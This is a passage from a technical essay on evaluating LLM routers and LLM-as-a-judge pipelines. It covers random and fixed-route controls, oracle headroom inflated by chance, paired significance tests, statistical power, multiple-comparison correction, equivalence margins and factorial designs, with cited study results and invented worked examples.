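The random lists could make suggestions worse than having no list. The instructions tell the language model to treat the first entry as what the person is working on, build the suggestion around it and quote its name. Given a random entry, a model that follows the instructions will offer to summarize a report the person has never opened. The 8.6-point gap therefore includes both the benefit of relevant names and the damage from irrelevant ones.

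The results for some models suggest that random lists do harm. Liu and colleagues also ran a version without the small model, in which the language model got no list and decided for itself when to help. GPT-5.4 scored 73.8 that way and 69.5 with random lists, even though the small model still chose when to help in the second case. Two other models did worse with random lists than with no help from the small model, while the remaining 11 did better. The instructions differed between the two versions, so the comparison is only weak evidence of how large the harm is.

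A *generic route*, such as the single general rubric suggested earlier for the rubric judge, helps to separate benefit from harm. Every item gets the same content, in the usual length and format. For the assistant, this could be a list with entries such as "the current file" and "the open application". The gap between chosen and random content then splits in two:

chosen − random = (chosen − generic) + (generic − random)

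The first bracket measures the benefit of fitting the content to the item, and the second mostly measures the harm from using content that doesn't fit. Suppose the rubric judge scores 80% with chosen rubrics and 73% with random ones. If a general rubric scores 78%, choosing rubrics adds 2 points, and the other 5 points of the gap come from the harm done by mismatched rubrics. If the general rubric scores 74%, choosing them adds 6 points.

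The split depends on the quality of the generic content. If developers tune the specialist rubrics much more than the general one, the first bracket will be too large, so the general rubric should get the same amount of tuning. The second bracket can also be negative. A misplaced specialist rubric may still contain better advice than a bland general one, in which case the random control understates the value of fitting rubrics to items.

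Comparison with random allocation can exaggerate a router's value in the same way if the expensive route lowers scores on average. Suppose escalation lowers the score by an average of 10 points, and a router escalates 20% of items without changing any result. Random escalation at that rate would lose 2 points, so the router would beat the random control by 2 points, even though never escalating would score the same and cost less. In LiteLLM's test, the rule-based router scored higher than its shuffle but lower than the cheapest model used for every prompt.

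## Why must a router also beat the best fixed route?

A random-routing control can show that a router's choices are better than chance, but not that routing was needed, because one route may be best for nearly every input.

Suppose model A answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 90, at the same price. B correctly answers 24 of the questions A gets wrong, but misses 4 that A gets right. A router that has learned only that B is usually better might send B 95 questions chosen at random and score 89 on average. That is nine points more than a coin toss between the models would score, but the gain comes entirely from using B more often. Shuffling the router's assignments among the questions would show this, because the shuffled version would also score 89 on average.

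A router with a little skill can beat its shuffle too. Suppose it keeps 20 questions on A, including one that only A gets right and three that only B gets right. It scores 90 + 1 − 3 = 88, which is above its shuffle's 86 but below the 90 that B scores alone.

In the notation of the previous section, R is 1 if the router sends an item to B, and D is B's score on the item minus A's. The router's lead over using B for everything is then:

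router − always B = −E[(1 − R)D]

The lead is positive only if B would do more harm than good on the items the router doesn't send to it. A router can have a positive covariance with D, and so beat random allocation, without meeting this condition.

The *best fixed route* is the route that scores best on data separate from the test when it is used for every item. For the rubric judge, it is the rubric that works best when used for every comparison. The data must be separate because choosing the fixed route by its test score would give it hindsight that the router doesn't have.

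Routers can beat the best fixed route. *SATzilla* (2011) describes a system that picks a solver for each logic problem, where the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. On randomly generated formulas, the system was on average more than three times faster than its best single solver and solved 20% more problems within the time limit.

### Every subset of verifiers as a rival

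In *RouteAudit*, Hu and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied when to debate) compared routers with every fixed route available to them. The task was GSM8K, the grade-school math test. Each problem came with two answers generated in advance, one from a small model and one from the larger Qwen3-4B, and the system had to output one of them. The small model was either Qwen3.5-0.8B, which was right on 45.1% of the test problems, or Qwen3.5-2B, which was right on 64.5%. Qwen3-4B was right on 89.3%. Before deciding, the system could pay for these verifiers:

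- *Small self-check*: the small model estimates whether its own answer is right.
- *Comparison*: a program checks whether the two answers agree, and Qwen3-4B judges them.
- *Large self-check*: Qwen3-4B estimates whether its own answer is right.

A router could use the problem and any verdicts it had already received to decide whether to request another. Hu and colleagues tested each small model with the first two verifiers and with all three, for a total of four settings. They used 1,024 problems for training, 256 for choosing among routers and fixed routes, and 1,319 for testing.

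The fixed routes were every nonempty subset of the verifiers, three in the smaller settings and seven in the larger ones, plus abstaining without making a call. Abstaining scores zero and costs nothing, so it is the best policy when calls are very expensive. If one call cost as much as a right answer is worth, no system that called a verifier could score above zero. A router that always abstained would then beat every subset of verifiers without distinguishing between problems. An earlier analysis by Hu and colleagues left abstention out of the fixed routes, and as a result, 12 of 28 combinations of setting and price wrongly appeared to let a router improve on the best fixed route.

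All routes also shared one rule for turning verdicts into an answer. Earlier runs had used a weighted vote for the first two verifiers but let the large self-check override the others whenever the system called it. A router that called this verifier therefore changed the rule as well as the evidence, and its score mixed the two effects. The shared rule is a small neural network that takes whichever verdicts the system has obtained, estimates each answer's chance of being right, and outputs the more likely one. Hu and colleagues applied it to the recorded choices of an older router. In one setting, accuracy rose to within 0.4 points of the full set of verifiers, although the router's calls were the same. In the other three, the router still lost by a wide margin.

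### One verifier did as well as all of them

Hu and colleagues used the 256 problems to pick a single verifier for each of the four settings. In three settings they picked the comparison verifier, which was exactly as accurate on the test as the full set, at 89.8%, 89.8% and 89.7%. In the fourth, they broke a tie by picking the large self-check because it was faster, and it scored 0.4 points below the full set on the test.

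Using one verifier for everything saves half or two-thirds of the calls that the full set makes, without a router. A developer who compared a router only with the full set might credit the router with that saving.

The extra verifiers added little because they failed on the same problems. With the 2B model, the small self-check was wrong on 93% of the problems that the comparison verifier got wrong. There was also little room for improvement, since always taking Qwen3-4B's answer would have scored 89.3%.

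Some of the older routers show how misleading it can be to test only against chance. These are the results with the 2B model and two verifiers, under the original combining rules:

| Policy | Accuracy | Calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with about as many calls | 72.3% | 1.33 |
| Router trained on labeled examples | 83.0% | 1.30 |
| Router trained on recorded rewards | 85.4% | 1.32 |
| Both verifiers every time | 89.8% | 2.00 |

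The routers beat chance by 10.7 and 13.1 points but lost to the fixed pair by 6.9 and 4.4 points. They made fewer calls than the pair, though the comparison verifier alone needs only one call per problem and scored 89.8% under the shared rule.

Hu and colleagues then trained 480 new routers, using six training methods, four sets of input features and five random seeds in each of the four settings. The routers' goal was to maximize accuracy minus a price for calls:

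utility = accuracy − 0.1 × (verifiers called / verifiers available)

With two verifiers available, one call per problem carries a 5-point penalty. At this penalty, which Hu and colleagues had chosen as their primary one, none of the methods beat the best fixed route in any setting. The most successful method matched it in both two-verifier settings by calling the comparison verifier for every problem. It had learned which route was best on average but nothing about individual problems. It would therefore easily beat a random choice of verifiers but only tie with a control that shuffled its own choices across problems.

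### How large a gain could the test have missed?

These results don't rule out a worthwhile gain from routing. An oracle that picked the best subset of verifiers for each problem in hindsight would have added 1.1 to 1.65 points of utility at the primary price, with upper bounds of 3.4 to 4.5 points (0.034 to 0.045 on the paper's scale). Hu and colleagues treated one point as the smallest gain that would matter in practice. They did not verify that the upper bounds achieve their nominal 95% coverage.

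The test had low *power* (the chance of detecting a real effect). In simulations with 1,319 problems, it detected a true gain of 3 points 44.1% of the time and a true gain of 1 point only 2.7% of the time. When Hu and colleagues added artificial gains of the same sizes to the real results, the test detected them 19.5% and 0.4% of the time.

Power was low because the test covered hundreds of comparisons at once, which requires wide intervals to avoid false alarms. In the first simulation, the intervals extended about 3.3 points on either side of the estimate on average, so a router with a true lead of 3 points would usually fail to show a clear gain. Across the four settings and 17 prices, no router chosen in advance had a statistically clear lead over the fixed routes. With so little power, we would expect roughly that result even if some routers were a point better.

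At other prices, the best router in the tested families sometimes beat the best fixed route, by up to 3.1 points. That happened in 9 of 64 combinations of setting and price, and only when the router was chosen from many by its test score.

The models were also small, and every verifier read the same two answers. A verifier that ran the calculations as code might fail on different problems, in which case the router's choice of verifier could matter more.

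Hu and colleagues recommend measuring *headroom*, the oracle's lead over the best fixed route, before training any routers. Measuring it first could have saved them most of the 480 training runs. Headroom can be small in other settings too. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the best single configuration scored 77.6%, and picking the best configuration for each benchmark in hindsight raised that only to 79.6%. Low headroom is a good reason not to train a router, though high headroom doesn't justify training one nearly as strongly.

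### When the headroom is luck

Suppose two identical judges each have an 80% chance of being right on every comparison, independently of each other. A router has to pick a judge before seeing the verdicts, so it will be right 80% of the time whichever judge it picks. An oracle that looks at the recorded verdicts and picks a correct one whenever there is one scores 96%, because at least one judge is right with probability 1 − 0.2² = 96%. A router can't gain any of those 16 points by choosing between these two judges.

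The records would even seem to show that the judges specialize. In about 16 of every 100 comparisons, only the first judge would be right, and in another 16 only the second would be. If we ran both judges again on either group, each would be right about 80% of the time.

Real specialists can produce almost the same oracle score. Suppose each judge is always right on its own half of the comparisons and right 60% of the time on the other half. Both still average 80%, and the oracle scores 100%. A router that recognizes the two halves would also score 100%. The oracle scores in the two examples differ by only four points, but routing could gain 20 points in this example and none in the other.

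The oracle for choosing between voting and debate has this problem too, since two runs of the same debate would also have disagreed on some questions.

Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2016) described this bias in *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, a paper on algorithm selection, the field *SATzilla* belongs to. Researchers in that field typically ran every solver once on each problem and kept the best result. Cameron and colleagues argued that this makes the oracle look better than it is, which helps explain why real selectors fell short of it.

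The inflation grows with the number of attempts. If ten models each have a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, the oracle score is about 65%, although no router could do better than 10%. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) reports that hindsight selection cut the leading model's error rate by 66% on average with one attempt and by 82% with ten, but a router that makes only one call can't use the other nine attempts.

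### Measuring the luck by asking 30 times

A single recorded answer can't show whether a model was reliable or lucky. Chen (2026), in *How Much of the Routing Gap Is Real?*, therefore used 30 responses from each of 11 open models to every question, about 395,000 in total. The questions were 500 from GSM8K, 500 competition problems from MATH-500, and all 198 from GPQA Diamond. For each question, the share of a model's 30 responses that were right estimates its chance of answering correctly.

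The highest of the 11 chances on a question is the *ceiling*, the best that any router committing to one model could expect. The oracle scores higher because it needs only one lucky answer from any model. A router's distance from the oracle then splits in two:

oracle − router = (oracle − ceiling) + (ceiling − router)

The difference between the oracle and the ceiling is due to chance. A system could capture it only by calling all 11 models and using a reliable checker to identify a correct answer. The rest of the oracle's lead is the most that a better router could gain.

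| Benchmark | Best single model | Ceiling | Oracle | Oracle − ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.3% | 99.0% | 99.4% | 0.4 points |
| MATH-500 | 82.6% | 87.7% | 91.3% | 3.5 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.4% | 82.7% | 87.8% | 5.1 points |

Chance accounts for about 12% of the gap between the best single model and the oracle on GSM8K, 41% on MATH-500 and 14% on GPQA Diamond. It matters only on questions where no model is fully reliable and at least two sometimes succeed. GSM8K had 13 of these questions, MATH-500 had 113 and GPQA Diamond had 73. On each benchmark, chance raised the oracle's score on these questions by an average of 14 to 16 points.

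These shares are probably too low, because even with 30 responses, luck raises the estimated ceiling somewhat. If 11 identical models each had a 50% chance on a question, the highest of their 11 estimates would average about 64%. A router would appear to have 14 points of headroom when it had none. This error may explain a good part of the 32-point gap between the best model and the ceiling on GPQA Diamond, where most models are unreliable on many questions.

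Chen also tested an actual router on MATH-500. For each question, the router found the 25 training questions with the most similar wording and picked the model that had done best on them. It scored 79.7% on 100 evaluation questions, while the best fixed model, chosen on the training questions, scored 80.0%. The ceiling was 85.0%, and the oracle scored 88.3%. Chance therefore accounted for 3.3 of the 8.6 points between the router and the oracle (38%), and for 40% of the gap between the fixed model and the oracle.

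That percentage depends on the router as well as the benchmark. If a worse router had scored 70%, the same 3.3 points would have been only 18% of its distance from the oracle. The chance component is therefore more informative in points than as a share of the distance to the oracle. A router may also be unable to close the remaining distance, because a model can be reliably right on a question for reasons that the question's wording doesn't reveal.

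The study has other limits. Chen, its only author, worked with archived responses and had seen results from them before designing the router test. The chance component on GPQA Diamond also ranged from 5.1 to 6.6 points, depending on the program used to extract and score the answers. But the problem is likely to affect other benchmarks. LLMRouterBench, for example, counts a question as solvable if any of its 33 models got it right, using one partly random response from each. Chen points out that nobody can tell from those single responses how much of the benchmark's roughly 20-point gap between routers and the oracle is luck.

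### Better ways to estimate headroom

With stronger models, chance can add fewer points to the oracle's score and still distort it. Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, collected 30 new responses from each of three models to the same 500 competition problems. The best model, Nemotron Nano, scored 96.1%, the ceiling was 97.4% and the oracle averaged 98.0%. An oracle built from one response per model scored from 97.4% to 98.6%, depending on which of the 30 responses it used. That 1.2-point range is about as wide as the 1.3-point gap between the best model and the ceiling.

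Chen also ran what amounts to a matched-compute control for the oracle. Calling Nemotron Nano three times produced at least one right answer on 98.0% of problems, the same as calling each of the three models once. Since one model can match the oracle score, that score is not evidence that the models have different strengths.

As a correction, *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026) runs every route twice and counts a question as solved only if some route was right both times. It calls the result a conservative floor, which is not true in general. Each of the two identical judges would be right twice with probability 64%, so at least one would be right twice on 1 − 0.36² = 87% of comparisons. That is lower than 96% but still above the 80% that a router could achieve.

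It is safer to choose each item's route on one set of runs and score it on another. With the identical judges, this gives 80%, because a judge that was lucky on the first run has no advantage on the second. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) used this method for an oracle that picked the best number of votes for each hard science problem. Scored on the same samples it chose from, the oracle beat a single answer by 14 points for a Qwen model and 17 for a Llama model. Splitting the samples in half lowered the oracle's score by 2.2 and 2.6 points when it could choose up to 32 votes, and a further check put the overstatement at 4 to 5 points. The paper lowered its estimates of the possible gain to 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama. The rules it tested for choosing the number of votes achieved little of even this smaller gain.

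## How are the arms combined into one experiment and read?

The vote, the random rubrics and the best fixed rubric each rule out a different explanation for a pipeline's lead, so it makes sense to run them all on the same items. Trial designers call each version under test an *arm*. Suppose the developers of the three-call rubric judge run six arms on 1,000 pairs of answers for which people have already picked the better one. These scores are invented:

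| Arm | Score |
|---|---|
| One call | 78.0% |
| Vote of three plain verdicts | 81.0% |
| Pipeline with random rubrics | 80.5% |
| Pipeline with a generic rubric of equal length | 81.5% |
| Pipeline with the best fixed rubric | 82.0% |
| Full pipeline | 82.5% |

### What each difference supports

The full pipeline scores 4.5 points higher than a single call. A vote over the same number of calls, with no rubric or review, scores 3.0 points higher than a single call, so the pipeline's lead at equal calls is only 1.5 points. That 1.5 points is the combined effect of everything else the pipeline does, including the review and the longer prompts.

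Matching the number of calls sometimes shrinks a lead only slightly. *PULSE* (2026) describes an agent that investigates sensor data about cancer survivors to predict, for example, their mood. The agent led a more rigidly structured system by 13.1 points when that system ran once, and by 12.6 points when that system took a vote of seven runs. The comparison matched calls but not tokens or the information available through tools, so better information could explain the agent's lead.

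The rubric judge, which chooses a rubric for each pair, scores 2.0 points higher than random rubrics. The generic rubric falls halfway between them, and its 1.0-point lead over random rubrics mostly reflects harm done by wrong rubrics. Unsuitable rubrics can do far more damage than this. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment in which naively generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy on a test for judges from 55.6% to 42.9%.

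Finally, the full pipeline scores 0.5 points higher than the best fixed rubric, so choosing a rubric for each pair adds only that much. The fixed rubric also uses less compute because it doesn't need the first call.

The size of a measured gain depends on the comparison. In *Reason or Recite* (2026), a judge picks between two specialist models' answers about traffic anomalies. The system scored 0.5043 when a rubric limited the judge's freedom to overturn the usual choice, and 0.4887 when the judge was simply told to pick the better answer. The paper attributes the whole gap of 0.0156 to the constraint. But always using the better specialist scored 0.4958, so the constrained judge gained 0.0085 over a fixed choice. The remaining 0.0071, nearly half of the gap, is the amount by which the unconstrained judge fell below that fixed choice.

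### Counting the pairs on which two arms disagree

The differences above could be luck. Because every arm judges the same 1,000 pairs, we can compare two arms pair by pair. Suppose the full pipeline and the vote are both right on 765 pairs and both wrong on 130. Only the pipeline is right on another 60, and only the vote is right on the remaining 45. Only those last 105 pairs can favor either arm, as the statistician Quinn McNemar noted in 1947. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applies McNemar's test to language models.

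With b pairs won by one arm, c by the other and n in total, the standard error of the lead is:

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(105 − 0.2) / 1,000 = 1.0 points

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from −0.5 to 3.5 points. It includes zero, so the pipeline may be no better than the vote.

If we ignored the pairing and combined the two arms' separate standard errors, the standard error of their difference would be 1.7 points instead of 1.0. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this reduction "free" because it requires no new data. Pairing reduces the standard error whenever two systems tend to get the same questions wrong.

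With invented counts for the other arms, the full set of comparisons looks like this:

| Full pipeline against | Only the pipeline is right | Only the other arm is right | Lead in points (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 90 | 45 | 4.5 (2.2 to 6.8) | below 0.001 |
| Vote of three | 60 | 45 | 1.5 (−0.5 to 3.5) | 0.17 |
| Random rubrics | 50 | 30 | 2.0 (0.3 to 3.7) | 0.03 |
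| Generic rubric | 40 | 30 | 1.0 (−0.6 to 2.6) | 0.28 |
| Best fixed rubric | 35 | 30 | 0.5 (−1.1 to 2.1) | 0.62 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two arms were equally good.

These intervals assume that the pairs are independent. If several pairs share a question, the experimenters should treat the question as the unit of analysis. Miller found that accounting for such groups made the standard error up to three times as large on real tests. The usual formulas also become unreliable on small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that 95% intervals contained a model's true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The router picks the style rubric for about 100 of the 1,000 pairs, so a separate accuracy figure for that rubric would need one of the alternatives they recommend,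 a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is designed for right-or-wrong scores.

### How many pairs are enough?

Before running the experiment, the developers can estimate how many pairs they need. If d is the share of pairs on which two arms disagree and δ is the lead they want to detect, a test at the usual 5% level has 80% power with about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ²

For the vote, d is 0.105 and δ is 0.015, so the test requires about 3,700 pairs. With 1,000 pairs, it would detect a true lead of 1.5 points only about 31% of the time. The smallest lead it can detect with 80% power is 2.8 standard errors, or 2.9 points with 1,000 pairs.

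Halving the lead quadruples the number of pairs needed to detect it. To detect the 0.5-point lead over the best fixed rubric, the developers would need about 20,000 pairs, even though those two arms disagree less often. If a lead that small wouldn't change what they build, they shouldn't run an experiment that large to detect it.

### Running each arm more than once

Repeating the experiment would give counts somewhat different from 60 and 45, because a model's outputs vary from run to run. Kübler and colleagues note that rounding errors cause this variation even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness.

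Averaging K runs of each arm divides the run-to-run part of the variance by K but doesn't reduce the part that comes from the choice of test pairs. Suppose run-to-run noise accounts for 0.070 of the 0.105 variance in the comparison with the vote. Running each arm five times on each pair reduces the total to 0.035 + 0.070/5 = 0.049. The developers then need about 1,700 labeled pairs instead of 3,700, but 8,500 runs of each arm instead of 3,700. Repeated runs make sense when labels are expensive relative to model calls.

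Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that run-to-run noise was usually greater than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval's 164 problems, an unpaired comparison of single runs needs a gap of about 11 points to reach significance, while a paired comparison of averaged runs needs 2 to 4 points.

With five runs on each of 1,000 pairs, experimenters should average the runs for each pair and then calculate the standard error across pairs, because runs on the same pair are not independent. They should not rely on the spread between runs alone, since it doesn't measure how the scores would change with different pairs. NIST, the US standards agency, makes a related distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and accuracy on the wider set they represent, which need different error estimates.

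Prompt wording is another source of variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that when error bars ignore prompt wording and the choice of judge model, they become less trustworthy as the dataset grows. Adding pairs narrows the interval around the result for one wording, and that wording may be unusually good or bad. For the rubric judge, the remedy is to run several paraphrases of every rubric, including the generic one.

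A final check compares the full pipeline with a second run of itself. If the analysis regularly finds a significant difference between the two runs, it is flawed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test of this kind.

### Allowing for several comparisons

Each comparison at the 5% level has a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm when the two arms are equally good. With five such comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm can approach 23%.

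Holm's method corrects for this. It orders the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. In the rubric judge's table, the lead over one call passes easily. The lead over random rubrics has the next smallest p-value, 0.03, which is above 0.05/4 = 0.0125, so the method stops there. Only the lead over one call remains significant, and it is the least informative about the rubrics.

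Six arms allow 15 pairwise comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for all 15 so that users can't test everything and then correct only for the results they report. The pipeline's developers can avoid such a severe correction by writing down a few comparisons in advance. If they name the comparison with the vote as their single main test, they can test it at the full 5% level and treat the rest as secondary.

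### "No significant difference" and "no difference"

The full pipeline has no significant lead over either the vote or the best fixed rubric. This does not show that all three are equally good, because almost any difference will fail to reach significance in a small enough experiment.

To show that two arms are practically the same, experimenters first choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a lead as large as the margin and the other to rule out an equally large deficit. In practice, they check whether the whole 90% interval falls inside the margin.

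Suppose the developers set a margin of 2 points in advance:

- *Best fixed rubric*: the 90% interval for the pipeline's lead runs from −0.8 to 1.8 points. It falls inside the margin, so the two are equivalent within 2 points.
- *Vote of three*: the interval runs from −0.2 to 3.2 points. The experiment has shown neither a difference nor equivalence, and the developers need more pairs.

With a margin of 1 point, the fixed rubric would fail too. If the two arms were truly equal, it would take about 4,000 pairs to show that they are within 1 point of each other. If the pipeline were truly 0.5 points better, it would take about 16,000 pairs, because the true difference would be half as far from the edge of the margin.

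Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found none with a numerical margin stated in advance. He also compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 math problems. Their scores were only 0.58 points apart, but one was right and the other wrong on 17.7% of the problems. The more often two models disagree in this way, the more problems it takes to show that they are equivalent. At this rate, showing equivalence within 2 points would take at least 2,730 problems.

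The margin needs a justification. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, used 10 points, so four models' scores in the two languages counted as equivalent despite significant differences of up to 4.8 points. With a 10-point margin, every arm in the rubric experiment, including the single call, would count as equivalent to every other. A sensible margin for a pipeline is the smallest gain that would justify its extra cost.

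Choosing the margin after seeing the data defeats the purpose of the test, because some margin is always wide enough to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) derives its margins from the data and describes them only as ruling out larger effects.

### Why the contributions need not add up

The arms can be arranged as a series of steps from 78.0% to 82.5%. Adding two more plain verdicts gains 3.0 points, replacing the vote with a generic rubric and a review gains 0.5, using the best fixed rubric gains 0.5, and choosing a rubric for each pair gains 0.5. These gains are not necessarily the separate contributions of each part, because the value of one part may depend on the others, and a different order could give different amounts.

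Content, for instance, may help only when there are enough calls to use it. A model that judges in a single call may pick a winner without applying the rubric carefully. A further call to review the verdict could catch contradictions with the rubric, and this would help more if the rubric suited the pair.

A *two-by-two design* tests this by running every combination of few or many calls with generic or matched content. The developers already have the two arms with three calls. They add two arms in which the model judges once and nobody reviews the verdict. For the matched version, they reuse the rubrics that the router picked in the full pipeline. Invented results might be:

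| | Generic rubric | Matched rubric | Gain from matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judging call | 79.0% | 79.0% | 0.0 points |
| All three calls | 81.5% | 82.5% | 1.0 point |

The *interaction* is the difference between the two gains:

(82.5 − 81.5) − (79.0 − 79.0) = 1.0 point

Compared with the top-left cell, extra calls alone add 2.5 points and matching alone adds nothing, but together they add 3.5, so 1 point comes from combining them. Developers who tested matched rubrics only with one call would discard them, even though removing them from the full pipeline would lower the score by 1 point.

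Medical researchers often use this design to test two treatments at once. The standard analysis, described in *Combining factorial and multi-arm multi-stage platform designs to evaluate multiple interventions efficiently*, compares everyone who got a treatment with everyone who didn't. This is efficient if the treatments don't interact. Here it would average the two gains and give 0.5 points as the effect of matching, which is wrong for both one call and three. *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials Extension of the CONSORT 2010 Statement*, a checklist for medical trials, therefore recommends that researchers state whether they expect an interaction and which groups they will mainly compare.

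### What real interactions look like

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, report all four cells for a judge based on GPT-5.4. The judge scores each of four answers to a question from 1 to 10 and is correct if the right answer gets the highest score. Their matched content was a one-sentence criterion for the type of question, such as checking the reasoning in mathematics.

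| | General instructions | With the criterion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | 71.7% | 74.7% | 3.0 points |
| Average of eight scores | 81.5% | 83.6% | 2.1 points |

The interaction is −0.9 points, so the two techniques overlap slightly, though this is probably within the noise for 1,753 questions. Another technique, showing the judge an example of a bad answer with its score, overlapped almost completely with repetition. It added 2.1 points with one score per answer and 0.2 with eight.

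The scoring rule may explain part of this. Lail and Markham counted every tie for first place as an error. Ties occurred on 20.4% of questions with one score, 17.4% with one score plus the criterion, and 4.5% with eight scores. Some of each gain may therefore come from breaking ties, and the criterion has fewer ties to break when there are already eight scores.

In *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?*, Lyu, Huang and colleagues (2026) extended the design to three factors by giving models failed programs to repair with every combination of extra reasoning, a specification of what the program should do, and test results. No two of these factors reinforced each other, so the invented rubric result, where calls and content do, is not the usual pattern. In large software projects, however, two kinds of information did reinforce each other. Telling a model only where to change the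 code did not help, and telling it only what to change helped about half as much as telling it both.

Lyu and colleagues also warn that a ceiling effect can be mistaken for overlap. If extra calls raise a judge to 97%, matched content can add at most 3 points, no matter how much it helped when the judge was at 79%.

An interaction is harder to detect than a simple gain because it is a difference between two differences. *Urgently seeking efficiency and sustainability of clinical trials in global health* notes that trials designed to test interactions often need four times as many participants as a two-arm trial. In the invented two-by-two, detecting the 1.0-point interaction takes about 11,000 pairs if each gain is measured with 70 disagreements per 1,000 pairs and the errors in the two gains are independent.

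Testing many interactions also makes false positives more likely. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) tested all 16 combinations of four features in a document-search pipeline. One feature raised the quality score by 0.51 when a second feature was off and by 0.27 when it was on. Of the eleven interactions, only this one had an interval that excluded zero. Chance alone would produce about one such result, according to the paper, and the interaction shrank when other models did the judging.

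Testing every combination of four features takes 16 arms, and each further feature doubles the number. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) ran a carefully chosen half of its 16 combinations. This keeps each feature's average effect separate from the interactions between pairs of features, but it mixes some of those interactions with one another. Developers who care about one interaction, such as the one between calls and content, are better off running all four combinations of those two features.

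### From patterns to conclusions

In this table, "ahead" means that a difference remains significant after correction, and "level" means that the 90% interval falls inside a margin set in advance.

| Pattern | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Ahead of one call, level with the matched vote | Extra calls can explain the gain, and the pipeline's idea adds nothing that matters beyond them. |
| Ahead of the matched vote, level with the generic rubric | Something in the pipeline helps, but matching rubrics to items does not. |
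| Ahead of random rubrics, level with the generic rubric | Wrong rubrics do harm, and the router's main benefit is avoiding them. |
| Ahead of random and generic rubrics, level with the best fixed rubric | A good rubric helps, but one is enough for every item. |
| Ahead of the matched vote and the best fixed rubric | The pipeline adds something beyond its call budget, and choosing a rubric for each item helps. |
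| Matched content helps more with many calls than with few | The combination deserves part of the credit, and neither part's gain can be stated without the other. |
| Neither ahead nor level | The experiment is too small to decide. |

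## What do the controls show about LLM judges?

Published studies of LLM judges rarely include all of these arms. Most compare a new design with a single call or the best member of a panel, and leave out random rubrics and random routes. Their results can still rule out some explanations, especially when the studies report cost as well as accuracy.

### Criteria and repeated scores

Lail and Markham's two-by-two results came from a wider comparison of ways to improve a judge. *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026), an earlier version of that study, gives the costs. The judge again has to find the best of four answers, and the table includes three sizes of GPT-5.4, the smallest of which is nano.

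| Judge | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, one score per answer | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| Full model, with a criterion | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| Full model, with a scored example of a bad answer | 73.8% | 1.5 |
| Full model, eight scores | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| Full model, criterion and eight scores | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| Mini, eight scores | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| Mini, criterion and eight scores | 81.5% | 1.2 |
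| Nano, one score | 52.3% | 0.1 |
| Nano, eight scores | 71.4% | 0.4 |

The one-sentence criterion adds no calls and few tokens, so extra compute probably doesn't explain the 3-point gain. The gain is therefore fairly good evidence that content can help. Lail also wrote the criteria before running any experiments, so he could not have picked them for their results. Accuracy on mathematics questions rose from 61.2% to 73.2%. These questions make up about a tenth of the total but account for roughly two fifths of the gain.

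It is less clear whether the criterion has to match the question. The study didn't test randomly assigned criteria, which might give a mathematics problem the sentence about refusing harmful requests, or a generic sentence of the same length. It also selected the criterion for each question using the benchmark's category labels. A deployed judge would have to work out the category itself and would sometimes get it wrong.

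Lail did run a control of this kind for the scored examples. In one version, the judge saw a good answer to another question from the same category, with its score. In the control, the example came from a different category. Both versions scored 72.4%, so matching the category made no visible difference. With eight scores per answer, none of the examples helped by more than 0.2 points.

Repeated scoring leaves the model and the prompt unchanged, so its 9.8-point gain can't come from better instructions. The gain probably comes from averaging out random variation. Outputs varied even at temperature zero, so averaging eight scores still raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%.

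Averaging also gives the judge a finer scale and therefore fewer ties, and Lail counted every tie for first place as an error. Breaking ties at random would pick the right answer in at most half of them. At that limit, the single-score judge would rise from 71.7% to 81.9% and the eight-score judge from 81.5% to about 83.8%, reducing the gain from 9.8 points to less than 2. The real success rate on ties would be lower, because some ties don't include the right answer and others involve three or four answers. Still, noise reduction could account for much less than 9.8 points, and scoring ties at their expected value would show how much less.

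The smaller model, Mini, with a criterion and eight scores, matched the full model with eight scores at about a quarter of the cost.

### Paying for more scores only when the judge is unsure

Lail also tested a form of escalation. Mini scored each answer eight times, and the full model then added one to eight scores, with more when Mini's scores varied more. With the full model limited to an average of two scores per answer, this method reached 74.9% on about 340 held-out questions, at a reported relative cost of 1.6.

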